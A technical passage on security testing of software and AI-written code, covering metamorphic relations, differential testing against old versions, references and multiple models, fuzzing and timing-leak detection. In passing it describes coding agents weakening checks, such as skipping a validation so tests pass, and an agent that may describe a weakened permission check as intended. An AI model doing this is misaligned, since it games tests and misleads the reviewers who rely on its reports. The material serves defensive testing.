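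| A user submits a form | Add special characters to a field | The reply is the same, or an error |
| A user logs in and carries on working | Move the clock forward by a year | The reply differs, because the system asks for a new password |

A catalogue's relations can assume a policy that a particular system doesn't have. For example, a system whose owners have decided against regular password changes will violate the last relation without being faulty.

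In the first study, Mai and colleagues tested a commercial healthcare system and Jenkins, a widely used program that builds and tests software automatically. They looked for 12 vulnerabilities of the kinds their relations address and found 10. The crawler's inputs alone revealed seven, and adding three short hand-written scripts for features the crawler couldn't operate revealed the other three.

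Of the 6,401 follow-up inputs, 32 (0.5%) raised false alarms. That rate understates the work of sorting alarms, because nearly all the inputs were harmless. The tests also identified 47 input sequences that triggered real vulnerabilities, so roughly two in five alarms were false. Sorting them is still manageable, especially since most of the false alarms occurred because the crawler had failed to record some pages that every user may open.

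The larger catalogue found 12 of 14 targeted vulnerabilities in Jenkins and Joomla, a system for managing websites. Between 0.13% and 0.19% of follow-up inputs caused false alarms, depending on how Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues collected the source inputs. One discovery was a previously unknown Jenkins fault, which received a CVE number.

The detection figure is somewhat inflated, because the relations themselves had discovered four of the 14 vulnerabilities. Three of those four concerned default settings, such as the lack of regular password changes. The relations found eight of the 10 vulnerabilities that were already on record. The tested versions of the two systems had 36 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger through the web interface, and the catalogue addresses only 13 of them. The relations are therefore good at finding the faults they describe, but a system that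 satisfies all 76 relations could still have many other faults.

### Choosing fewer source inputs

Relations can take a long time to run, because each source input may produce follow-up inputs for many users, addresses and attack strings. On Jenkins, one relation turned 160 source inputs into more than 200,000 follow-up inputs and ran for about 12 days. *AIM* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Marquer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that chooses a smaller set of source inputs. The tool groups inputs that lead to similar pages through similar actions, then looks for the selection that takes the least time to run while still covering every group.

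| System | All source inputs | Selected source inputs | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | 38,307 minutes | 6,141 minutes | 84% |
| Joomla | 20,703 minutes | 3,697 minutes | 82% |

The reduced times include the 22 minutes AIM took to select the inputs. In each of 50 repetitions, the selected inputs could still reveal all 12 vulnerabilities that the full sets had revealed, nine in Jenkins and three in Joomla.

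That result is for the best of 18 configurations. Only two of the 18 kept every vulnerability in both systems, and some lost two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Joomla. Since the researchers chose the best configuration on the same two systems, it may lose some vulnerabilities on another system. Choosing inputs at random kept 75% of the detections in Jenkins and 49% in Joomla, so the grouping helps. But even the reduced Jenkins run takes more than four days of machine time.

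### 3,700 snippets and a judge that ran nothing

Peng and colleagues applied the idea of metamorphic relations to AI-written code in July 2026. They gave each of 148 programming prompts to five fairly small open models five times, producing 3,700 Python and C snippets. They assessed each snippet against nine relations, each for a different kind of weakness. At least one relation was violated by 68.8% of the snippets, while four static analysers together flagged 34.2%.

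The study compared two ways of reading code, one by an AI model and one by conventional static analysis tools. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each snippet, decided which relations applied, and predicted whether the code would violate them. Nobody ran the code, so the study can't show that metamorphic testing finds twice as many vulnerabilities as static analysis.

Most of the nine rules don't compare two results either. The always-true condition does, and it had the lowest violation rate, at 11.5% of the snippets it applied to. The path traversal rule adds a path that leads outside the permitted folder and requires the program to deny access. That is a useful property, but checking it doesn't involve the reply to the original path. The rule on hard-coded passwords, which forbids writing a password into the program text, has no follow-up input, and the catalogue lists "static analysis"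 in place of a transformation. This rule had the highest violation rate, 79.1%, and Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues list the same weakness among those that their metamorphic method cannot address.

The password rule explains only part of the gap. It accounts for 651 violations, but at least 226 of the snippets that broke it also broke the rule on permission checks. Without the password rule, the total would still be at least 57%.

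A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many of the judge's alarms are false. Peng and colleagues reviewed 36 judgments by hand in a pilot and report high accuracy, but give no error rate. Even a modest error rate would matter, because a snippet counts as insecure if it fails any rule, and about two rules applied to the average snippet. The judge that Patir and colleagues tested wrongly rejected about 14% of secure cases, even with an execution trace. If the judge in Peng's study made such errors at the same rate, independently for each rule, it would flag about 26% (1 − 0.86²) of secure snippets to which two rules applied.

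The analysers' figure is just as hard to interpret. Flawfinder, which searches C code for the names of dangerous functions, flagged 1,130 of the 1,266 snippets that any analyser flagged. It doesn't examine Python, so the other three tools flagged at most 136 of the 2,025 Python snippets. Flawfinder flagged 823 files for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and the judge flagged 785, but either count could be closer to the true number.

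The judge and the analysers disagree widely about permission checks. The judge reported 536 missing or faulty checks, and the analysers reported none. That makes the 536 snippets worth testing, but it doesn't show how many of them an attacker could exploit. Finding out would require completing the snippets where necessary, running them on source and follow-up inputs, and comparing the results. Peng and colleagues list executable relations as future work.

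### Rewording the prompt

The transformation can also apply to the request that produced the code. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, start from the idea that two prompts with the same meaning should lead to programs that behave in the same way. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to write a program from the original prompt.
2. Have the model reword the description, and write a new program from each rewording.
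3. Generate up to 20 test inputs by fuzzing the original program.
4. Run all the programs on those inputs, and flag the original if more than half of the others disagree with it on at least one input.

In a test on 164 short Python tasks, GPT-4 got 24 wrong, and the method caught 18 of those faulty programs. It also flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones, a false-rejection rate of 8.6%. Repeating the original prompt instead of rewording it caught 14 faulty programs, so the rewording seems to help, although a difference of four programs is small. Flagging any disagreement caught 20 but raised the false-rejection rate to 22.1%.

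Wang and Zhu found that faulty programs usually escaped detection because the rewordings were too similar. One task was to count the *n*-digit numbers that begin or end with 1, and its rewordings changed little more than "total quantity" to "total amount". The model made the same mistake each time, so the programs' outputs matched and the metamorphic relation held.

Shared mistakes can also make a correct program lose the vote. In one prompt, the task was to write a function that removes every number occurring more than once, so that 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. In the reworded prompts, the task was to eliminate "repeating integers" or "duplicate integers", which a model could easily interpret as keeping one copy of each. If most of the new programs return 1, 2, 3, they outvote the correct program.

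These were functional faults, and results would probably be worse for security flaws. If only rare inputs trigger a flaw, 20 inputs are likely to miss it. Even with the file-path tokens used earlier, 20 inputs would reach the prefix fault only about 2% of the time. A faithful rewording also omits whatever the original omitted, such as whether a share covers one file or a whole folder, so the new programs may all make the same wrong assumption.

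Asking for secure code in one of the prompts might separate such programs better than rewording does, since that reminder changed the results of three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested. The two prompts would no longer mean the same thing, so a disagreement between the programs wouldn't prove that either was wrong. But if one program refused a request that the other allowed, a person could check that request against the policy.

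## Differential testing

Wang and Zhu's method ends with differential testing, which means running several programs on the same inputs and looking for disagreements. William McKeeman described the technique in 1998 in *Differential Testing for Software*. He tested C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing what the compiled programs did. If one compiler crashed or gave a different result, he had found a possible bug, even though nobody had worked out what the random program should do.

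Suppose *f* and *g* are two programs that should do the same job. A differential test looks for an input *x* with

*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*).

As before, *H*(*x*) is the set of outcomes that the policy forbids for *x*. If any input *x* triggers a fault in *f* but not in *g*, then *f*(*x*) is in *H*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) is not, so the results differ. The tester will see this difference as long as they compare the part of the behaviour where the harm appears. Comparing the programs doesn't reveal a fault when both do the same forbidden thing.

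Someone testing AI-written code can choose among three comparisons.

| Comparison | When it is possible | What a difference may mean | Faults it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version against new | After an edit to existing code | A regression, a repair or an intended change | Faults the old version already had |
| Candidate against a trusted reference | When a reviewed program already does the same job | A fault or a valid alternative | Faults the reference shares |
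| Several independently written programs | When several models or people can write the same program | A fault in at least one program, or an unclear request | Mistakes that all the programs share |

### The old version against the new

When a coding agent edits existing code, the tester already has a second program, because the old version is still in the project's history. For the file service, the test sends each request to both versions and reports those that only the new version serves:

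```
repeat n times:
    start both versions with the same files and shares
    request = random requester, owner and path to a file
    old = read_A(request)
    new = read_B(request)
    if old is a refusal and new is not:
        report request
```

Both versions need a fresh start because a request could change the stored data, and later replies would then differ for that reason alone.

Suppose the users are alice, alice2, bob and mallory. Alice has notes.txt and report.txt, alice2 has notes.txt, and bob has plan.txt. The only share lets bob read alice's report.txt. If each request combines a requester, an owner and the path from that owner's folder to one of the four files, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests, few enough to try them all.

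| Version A | Version B | Requests | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | 56 | No difference |
| serves | serves the same file | 5 | No difference |
| refuses | serves | **3** | Possible security regression |
| serves | refuses | 0 | Lost feature or repaired vulnerability |

The three requests in bold are alice asking for "../alice2/notes.txt" in her own folder (the prefix fault), bob asking for alice's notes.txt (the sharing fault), and bob asking for "../alice2/notes.txt" in alice's folder (both faults combined). The marker check needed a record of who may read what, but this test code contains none because version A's refusals provide that information.

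This only works where version A is right. Suppose version A had also lacked the final slash in its folder check. Both versions would give alice the notes of alice2, so the test would no longer report her request. It would still report Bob's request for the same file, because version A would refuse him at the permission check. If version A had both faults, the two versions would agree on all 64 requests and the test would report nothing, even though three of those requests leak a file. Similarly, comparing two releases of pip that both contained the prefix fault would not have revealed it.

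The tester can reduce this risk by also applying the marker check to the same requests. A new feature needs that check in any case.

### Reaching the changed code

In a large project, the hard part is often finding an input that runs the changed code at all. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, describe a tool that does this for pull requests in Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change that developers review before adding it to a project. Hu and colleagues say that a test exposes a behavioural difference if one of these is true:

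- only one version ends in an error
- both end in errors, but of different types
- neither ends in an error, but the outputs differ

The tool works in four steps:

1. **Find a public way in.** Many changed functions are internal, so users can't call them directly. DiffTestGen traces which functions call the changed one, which functions call those, and so on, until it reaches functions that users can call. It keeps up to five of the shortest routes.
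2. **Generate tests.** A language model receives the change, the routes and the relevant documentation, and writes tests meant to expose a difference. If a test fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to repair it.
3. **Measure coverage of both versions.** The tool counts how many of the changed lines the tests run. If some remain, it shows the model the test that came closest to them, marks the missed lines in the code and asks for more tests. It stops when coverage is complete or no longer rises.
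4. **Discard unstable results.** The tool removes incidental details such as timestamps from the outputs and runs each test again on both versions. If either result changes between runs, it drops the test.

The coverage measure in step 3 is

(covered lines in old version + covered lines in new version) / (changed lines in old version + changed lines in new version).

Counting changed lines in both versions matters for security because deleted lines exist only in the old one. If an agent's only change is to remove a four-line permission check, the new version contains no changed lines, so there would be nothing to count in that version alone. With the combined measure, a test that never reaches the old check scores 0%.

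DiffTestGen exposed a behavioural difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects and covered 90.7% of the changed lines on average. Most of these differences were presumably intended, so the 78.2% measures how well the tool finds differences, not how often changes are faulty.

Giving the test generator routes to the changed code helped more than generating more tests. On 439 of the pull requests, DiffTestGen exposed differences in 350, while Testora, the earlier tool it builds on, exposed them in 251. Generating five times as many tests with Testora raised its total only to 277, but adding just the route information raised it to 330. In one case, the change was a single line in the machine-learning library Keras, and every test Testora generated failed because it tried to load a module that didn't exist.

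Attackers usually have to start from a public entry point too, so a difference found this way is often one an outsider could trigger. But the projects in this study are libraries, where a public entry point is a function that other programmers call. For a web service, the tester would need to start from the requests the service accepts.

The changes were also small, averaging about 12 changed lines in the larger of the two datasets, and Hu and colleagues excluded any that touched more than three source files. Coding agents often make larger changes, and most of the regressions that Agyekum and Santos found came with restructuring. The tool may perform worse on such changes.

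Two of DiffTestGen's design choices need adjusting for security tests. First, it compares only outputs and error types, so it would miss a new version that gives the same reply but also opens a forbidden file or deletes something it shouldn't. A tester can add the list of opened files and the stored data to the comparison. Second, it discards unstable tests, which removes false alarms but would also remove a test for a flaw that depends on timing, such as the OpenSSH bug. A safer approach is to set unstable tests aside and run them many more times.

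### Judging whether a difference is intended

Three differences in a file service are easy to check by hand, but DiffTestGen produced 4,189 tests that exposed a difference on those 439 pull requests. A team that used it on every change would need a way to sort the tests.

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, proposes using the stated purpose of the change. His tool, Testora, generates tests, runs them on both versions and passes any difference to a language model, along with the pull request's title, description and discussion. The model answers five questions, and Testora reports the difference only if the answers amount to yes on all of these points:

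1. The difference is noteworthy and not just a change of wording or formatting.
2. It isn't the result of randomness.
3. The test uses only public functions.
4. The test's inputs are legal according to the documentation.
5. The difference doesn't match what the developer meant to do.

For example, a pull request for the scientific library SciPy was described as letting a statistical function accept more kinds of data. On an ordinary list of numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. The description didn't call for a different result, so Testora reported the difference. The developers had already merged the change without noticing the difference.

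Testora found 19 regressions in four Python projects. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and the developers confirmed ten. He also labelled 164 differences by hand, of which 25 were unintended. Testora recognised 60% of those 25, and 58% of the differences it reported were unintended. When the model was asked only whether each difference was intended, it recognised 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of the differences it reported were unintended. These figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

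Some of Testora's filters can hide security regressions. The fourth condition can dismiss the requests that an attacker would send. Testora also discards any test on which both versions raise an error. If "refused" and "not found" are both errors, it would miss the edit that lets mallory discover alice's file names. DiffTestGen's definition would count that change as a difference if the two errors have different types.

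For a permission check, the single question may be better despite its false alarms, because a person can quickly compare an old refusal with the policy. If the agent that made the change also describes its purpose, it may present a weakened check as intended, for example as "simplify the sharing rules". The tester should give the model the user's original request instead.

### Tests that should fail on a faulty change

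Meta has built a system that consults the engineer. It relies on a distinction between two uses of generated tests, described in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025). A hardening test passes when added and guards against later mistakes. A catching test is meant to reveal a fault in the change under review by failing before the change is merged.

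Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how Meta generates catching tests for changes it considers risky. A language model reads the change, infers its purpose and lists ways the implementation could go wrong. For each risk, the system builds a mutant, a copy of the old program with that fault deliberately added. It then writes a test that passes on the old program and fails on the mutant, and runs the test on the real change. If the test fails there too, the change may contain a fault like the one in the mutant.

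This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it generated tests for. A simpler method, which treats the change itself as the mutant, did so for 4.0%. Most of these failures were harmless results of intended changes, so Meta filtered the failures with fixed rules and several AI judges, which cut human reviewers' work by about 70%.

Several of the rules that mark a failure as suspicious fit security regressions well:

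- The stated purpose was only to rearrange code or remove unused code, but some behaviour changed.
- A value switched from true to false, or from false to true, without an obvious reason.
- Someone's access rights changed, although the edit didn't concern their role.

Version B meets the first condition, since someone had only asked the agent to tidy the function.

When a failure looked serious enough, the team sent the engineer a short message that described the old and new behaviour and asked whether the change was expected. For the file service, the message could be: "Bob used to be refused alice's notes.txt and now receives it. Is that expected?" Of the 41 messages, eight led to a confirmed bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one, so Becker and colleagues consider the rate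 acceptable.

The numbers are small and cover bugs in general. They also come from a setting where the engineer who is asked has just submitted the change and knows it well. Someone who approved an agent's work without reading it may not know the answer, although the question about bob requires knowing the sharing policy, not the code.

Skipping the question and accepting the new behaviour would be a mistake. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests which fail on the old version and pass on the new one. It succeeded for 383 of 426 pull requests. The tests protect a change from later damage, so the agent treats the new code as the specification. Given version B, it could write a test that requires the service to send bob alice's notes.txt. If a team added that test to its fixed suite, the test would fail when someone later repaired the sharing fault.

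### A candidate against a trusted reference

Developers sometimes already have a program they trust to do the same job as the agent's code, such as a mature library that the agent is rewriting in another language, or the official repair of a bug that the agent has also tried to repair. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used official repairs as the trusted programs. They collected 877 patches, written by three coding tools, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 issues.

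The PatchDiff tool uses a language model to generate tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or vice versa. It keeps a test only if it passes 20 times out of 20 with one patch and fails at least once with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches. Running all of the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, would have missed 215 of the 260.

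One of these patches shows how an agent can weaken a check while fixing a bug. In the mathematics library SymPy, a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates also rejected some ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which made the ordinary points work again and the tests pass. PatchDiff then generated a test with an imaginary coordinate and evaluation off, which the agent's version accepted and the developers' version rejected. Nobody could attack SymPy this way, but an agent would make the same kind of mistake if it fixed a permission check that wrongly denied access by skipping the check.

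Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The share of incorrect patches in the sample could therefore be between 29%, if all the undecided ones are correct, and 95%, if none are. In half of the 22 incorrect patches, the agent solved the issue but broke something else.

In 21 of the 77 cases, behaviour differed because the agent's patch changed something that the developers' patch left alone. In only four did it differ because the agent's patch left out a change that the developers made. Some of the agent's additions were extra safety checks, so a tester can't assume that an unrequested change is harmful, but each one is worth checking.

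The large undecided group is a reason not to treat the reference as the only right answer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that two correct patches may return different permissible outputs or handle unspecified inputs differently. A plain comparison of outputs would flag the four safe Markdownify solutions that differed from the official fix. Comparing only whether the harmful effect occurs avoids most of these false alarms.

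A trusted program can also be wrong, and the comparison then misses the fault if the candidate comes from the same source. For example, comparing pip's faulty function with the apparent copy in Trellix's protective code would have shown no differences.

### Several programs written independently

When there is neither an old version nor a reference, a tester can have several models write the same program and compare the results. This relies on the models making different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption about human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on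 every version. Most versions failed very rarely, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the tests, far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were hard for everybody, and students working separately made equivalent mistakes there.

AI models show the same tendency. The Last Secure Code Benchmark gave the same 450 tasks to six models, and Wu and colleagues counted how many of them wrote working, secure code for each task.

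| Models that secured the task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 252 | 62 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 22 | 19 |

If the six models' successes had been independent, multiplying their failure rates would give about 107 tasks that no model secured. The actual number was 252. All six models also secured the same 19 tasks, although independence would have made even one such task very unlikely. Some tasks are easier than others for every model to secure.

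A secure program can expose a vulnerable one only on tasks that some models secured and others didn't. There are 179 of those, so comparing all six models this way could reveal a fault on at most about 40% of all tasks. The real figure is lower because "not secured" includes code that doesn't work. If five models secured a task and the sixth wrote code that doesn't compile, there is no vulnerable program to expose. Two vulnerable programs may occasionally fail on different attacks and so reveal each other, but this is too rare to rely on.

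Five tasks from the benchmark show how the models split.

| Task | Secure | Vulnerable | Does an attack input reveal a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read image files (libheif) | 5 models | 1, which crashes on certain malformed images | Yes |
| Attach a disk with a system command | 4 models | 2, which run extra commands hidden in a path | Yes |
| Import settings from YAML files | 2 models | 3; the sixth model's code doesn't compile | Yes |
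| Fetch a model description from an address (LocalAI) | None | 6, which read any file on the server | No |
| Store the password for a signing key (syft) | None | 6, which print it in reports | No |

In the disk task, the secure programs pass the command as a list of arguments, while the vulnerable ones join it into one string for the shell. All six behave identically on ordinary paths, but with a path such as "/data; echo test", only the vulnerable programs run the second command. The tester therefore needs a generator that produces such paths.

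No input separates the programs in the last two rows in this way. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, lets a user supply the address of a model description, and an address that begins with "file://" refers to a file on the server. All six models wrote code that reads whatever file the address names, including the server's list of user accounts. The official fix allows only files inside the models folder, but the specification did not include that limit. A property such as "no file outside the models folder is returned" would catch all six programs, but someone must first decide that this is the rule.

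Models can also make the same mistakes because they have memorised the same code. Security experts audited 20 failed attempts by each of six models and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so most literally of the six. Two models from different companies that have both memorised the same vulnerable function are no more independent than pip and the code that Trellix copied from it. This should be less of a problem for projects that aren't public, since the models can't have seen their code.

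When programs disagree, taking the majority's answer is risky. On 97 of the 179 split tasks, only one or two of the six models wrote secure, working code, so the vulnerable programs could easily outnumber the secure ones. In the YAML task, three working programs accepted the malicious file and two rejected it. The tester should check every disagreement against the policy, even if only one program refuses the request.

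## Which kinds of vulnerability each method can find

The disk and YAML tasks suit differential testing because the attack makes a vulnerable program do something a tester can record, such as run an extra command. Other vulnerabilities do not show in the program's output. Testers can expose many of these with extra setup, such as a memory checker or a second user account, but some are hard to detect even then.

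Few research tools include an oracle designed for security. Wienczkowski compared 12 systems that use the results of earlier runs to guide their tests, or that combine testing with program analysis, and only two had such an oracle. SAGE looks for memory corruption, and Securify checks Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, against known vulnerability patterns. The other ten relied on general signals such as crashes, successful compilation and how much code the tests reached, which don't show that someone got in without a valid login.

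Even a count of two security-specific oracles is generous, because it includes Securify, which analyses a contract in a single pass and, according to the survey's own comparison, uses no feedback. Without Securify, the only one left is for memory errors.

### Effects that one run can show

Property-based testing and fuzzing are suited to finding memory errors. To catch the errors that don't cause a crash, the tester runs the program with a sanitizer or another memory checker. The property is then the same for every program (no input may set off the checker), so nobody has to write a policy. *DifFuzz* (Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu, 2018) lists OpenSSL, OpenSSH and PHP among the many programs in which the fuzzer AFL has found bugs and vulnerabilities.

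Reaching the fault is the harder part. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write inputs that trigger 344 known vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. The best combination of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, succeeded on 58%. Many faults in browser engines appear only after the engine has optimised a piece of code or arranged its memory in a particular way, and simple random inputs rarely cause either.

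For injection, the test must show that the program executed the attacker's text. In the disk task, Wu and colleagues injected a command that prints a marker. A tester who does the same should make sure that the marker can't appear for another reason, such as an error message that repeats the input. Injecting a calculation is safer. If the input contains an instruction to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 and the output contains 7006652, something has executed the instruction. Testing for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser, requires a browser because the script doesn't run on the server.

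Property-based tests and the always-true relation can both find injection vulnerabilities, but they can miss delayed injection. For example, a note that someone saves today may end up in a command that a reporting program runs at night, so the test has to run that program too.

To detect path faults, the tester plants files with markers outside the permitted folder, which reveal forbidden reads. The tester also compares the files outside the folder before and after the request to detect forbidden writes. Any of the three methods can use these observations. Tests that run only on Linux will still miss an attack that uses a backslash, which separates folders on Windows.

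A program deserializes data when it turns stored text or bytes back into objects. This is dangerous when the data can name a class that has side effects when an object is created from it, as in the YAML task. Wu and colleagues used four attack files for that task. Three make a vulnerable server create a marker file, and the fourth makes it connect to a listener that the tester controls. The corresponding property is that importing a file creates no other files and opens no connections. Random YAML almost never names a dangerous class, so the generator needs a list of dangerous classes. The right list depends on which libraries are installed, and the test will miss attacks that use an unlisted class.

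In server-side request forgery, the attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This is harmful because the server can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't. The tester sets up a decoy server at an internal address and records every contact, which detects the forged request even when the reply to the attacker reveals nothing. A metamorphic test can start from a permitted address, replace it with the decoy's address or with a public address that redirects to the decoy, and check that the request fails.

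No testing tool can supply the list of locations a program is allowed to access. In the LocalAI task, GPT-5.6-Sol finished with its own check, which read local files only from inside the models folder. The check therefore could not reveal that the program would also read files anywhere else.

### Effects that depend on who is asking

Testing access control requires a second user account. Metamorphic testing suits access-control vulnerabilities best when nobody has recorded which users may do what. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues found that metamorphic relations can cover all four authorization activities in the OWASP testing guide. Crashes and similarly obvious failures are enough to determine the result for only two of the guide's 90 activities.

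Metamorphic relations can also test how a site handles sessions. When someone signs up, the site must issue a new session identifier. If it keeps the old one, an attacker who planted that identifier in the person's browser can take over the session. Differential testing is a good choice when an agent has edited existing permission checks.

Another access-control fault is cross-site request forgery, where a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites often prevent this by putting a secret token in their forms. The tester can repeat a valid request without the token and check that the site rejects it.

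Finding information exposure requires planting secrets and searching everything the program produces for them, including logs and error pages. In the syft task, the password appears in reports, so a test that checked only whether signing worked would miss the leak. A noninterference test can detect a leak even when the program has encoded the secret. Neither test detects leaks of data that nobody has identified as secret.

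### Faults behind correct results

Weak cryptography usually doesn't change a program's ordinary results. For example, users can still log in normally to a site that stores passwords with MD5. A tester can set a known password, calculate its MD5 hash and search the database for that hash, but must repeat this for each weak method and each likely way of combining the password with other data.

Comparing a program with an independent implementation can catch mistakes in a calculation. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for mathematical proof. In the agents' implementation of the SSH protocol, two fields were in the wrong order in the formula for the encryption keys. The code passed every proof and completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, but the first encrypted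 message failed because OpenSSH used the right formula. This kind of comparison would miss a weakness that both programs share, such as the use of MD5, because their results would agree.

A property-based test can check that random tokens, such as those in password-reset links, never repeat. This can detect a generator with too few possible values. If there are only a million, 3,000 tokens will include a repeat about 99% of the time. A generator can avoid repeats and still be predictable, for instance because it is seeded with the current time. To test for that, the tester restarts the program twice with the clock set to the same moment and checks that the first tokens differ. Generators that are predictable in other ways would pass both tests.

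A hard-coded secret is the same in every copy of the program, so a tester can check for one by installing two separate copies, logging in to one and presenting its session token to the other. If the second copy accepts the token, the two probably share a signing key. This test would miss a hidden password built into the program, since no generator will produce it.

Detecting resource exhaustion requires a clock, a memory limit or a count of executed instructions. A fixed time limit can miss a dangerous growth rate. Suppose a search takes one second on 10,000 characters and four seconds on 20,000. It passes a two-second limit on the shorter text, but if the time keeps quadrupling with each doubling, a million characters will take almost three hours. A metamorphic test that doubles the input and compares the running times reveals this pattern. AI models can produce slow code. In Wu and colleagues'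 audit of failed attempts, the main causes of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were deadlocks, slow pattern matching and page-building code whose running time grew with the square of the input size.

A race condition is a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. For example, if a customer sends two requests at once to spend the same gift card, both may check the balance before either reduces it, and the customer spends the money twice. The property to test is easy to state (total spending never exceeds the card's value), but an ordinary run rarely produces the harmful order. If one run in 500 does, a tester needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Pausing one request between the check and the payment takes far fewer runs, but the tester must already suspect a fault there.

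Lee and colleagues deal with unpredictable faults by running each attack several times. They accept a vulnerability as reproduced if any run triggers it, but accept a repair only if no run on the repaired program triggers it. Testers should use the same standard for race conditions.

### Timing leaks

A program can always return the right answer and still reveal a secret through its running time. For example, a password check might compare one byte at a time and stop at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is correct. Trying every possible 16-byte secret could take 256¹⁶ guesses, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but an attacker who can measure how many bytes matched needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096.

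Detecting this requires a form of noninterference that compares costs instead of replies. Let *c* be the cost of a run, such as its time or the number of instructions executed. For every public input *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′, a program without a timing leak satisfies

*c*(*P*(*s*, *x*)) = *c*(*P*(*s*′, *x*)).

Nilizadeh and colleagues point out that almost no realistic program meets this condition exactly, and that an attacker may be unable to measure a tiny difference. Their tool, DifFuzz, therefore searches for the public input and pair of secrets that make the difference

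*δ* = |*c*(*P*(*s*, *x*)) − *c*(*P*(*s*′, *x*))|

as large as possible. Although they call the method differential fuzzing, it runs one program on two related inputs, which makes it a metamorphic test. The search works as follows:

1. Split a test file into a public input and two secrets.
2. Run the program once with each secret and count the instructions.
3. Keep the file if it gives the largest difference so far or reaches new code.
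4. Change one of the kept files at random and repeat.

On a 16-byte password check, DifFuzz took less than five seconds to find two secrets for which the program executed different numbers of instructions. Within 69 seconds it found the largest possible difference, 47 instructions, where one secret matched the guess completely and the other didn't match at all. Random secrets would almost never produce a complete match, but DifFuzz can build one up gradually because each extra matching byte increases the difference. On a corrected check that always compares every byte, it found no difference in 30 minutes.

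Nilizadeh and colleagues also found previously unknown leaks in Apache FtpServer, a file-transfer program, whose developers confirmed and fixed them. In the web server Jetty, they found that a repair had not fully removed a leak. Jetty had replaced its early-stopping comparison with one that goes through all the characters, and a static analyser classified the new code as safe. But one step in the loop took either two or three instructions, depending on whether the characters matched. On long inputs, this added up to an average difference of 5,454 instructions. On short passwords, the difference is so small that the repaired code may be safe in practice.

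DifFuzz can't prove that a program has no leak, and someone has to decide whether a difference it finds is large enough to matter. Because it counts instructions, it also misses timing differences caused by hardware, such as memory accesses that take longer when the data isn't in the processor's cache.

A statistical test measures the actual time instead. The tool dudect, by Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede (2016), in *Dude, is my code constant time?*, needs only around 300 lines of C and no model of the hardware. CRoCS MUNI, a research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, explains that dudect runs the program with two classes of secret input and compares the measured times. One test it can use is Welch's *t*-test, which calculates

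*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average times for the two classes, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of measurements. A value far from zero means that the difference is unlikely to be chance.

Code with a small timing leak can pass a test with few measurements and fail one with many. Suppose the averages differ by two processor cycles and both standard deviations are 100 cycles. With 10,000 measurements in each class, *t* is about 1.4, and chance alone produces a value at least that far from zero about one time in six. With a million in each class, *t* is about 14, which chance practically never produces. Large leaks are much easier to find. In the tool's documentation, Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede show dudect rejecting a password check based on a standard C comparison function after 370,000 measurements,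 with a *t* of 1,271.

In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) compared several such tools on new digital signature schemes submitted to the American standards agency NIST and designed to resist quantum computers. They reported 26 issues to the schemes' developers, who had fixed five by publication. Three of those five were in LESS and Mirath, where dudect detected no leaks. These three leaks concerned which memory locations the program used, which an attacker on the same machine might learn through the cache even if the total running time hardly changed. The researchers also sorted keys into classes by only three chosen bits for each scheme, so dudect might have found more with other classes.

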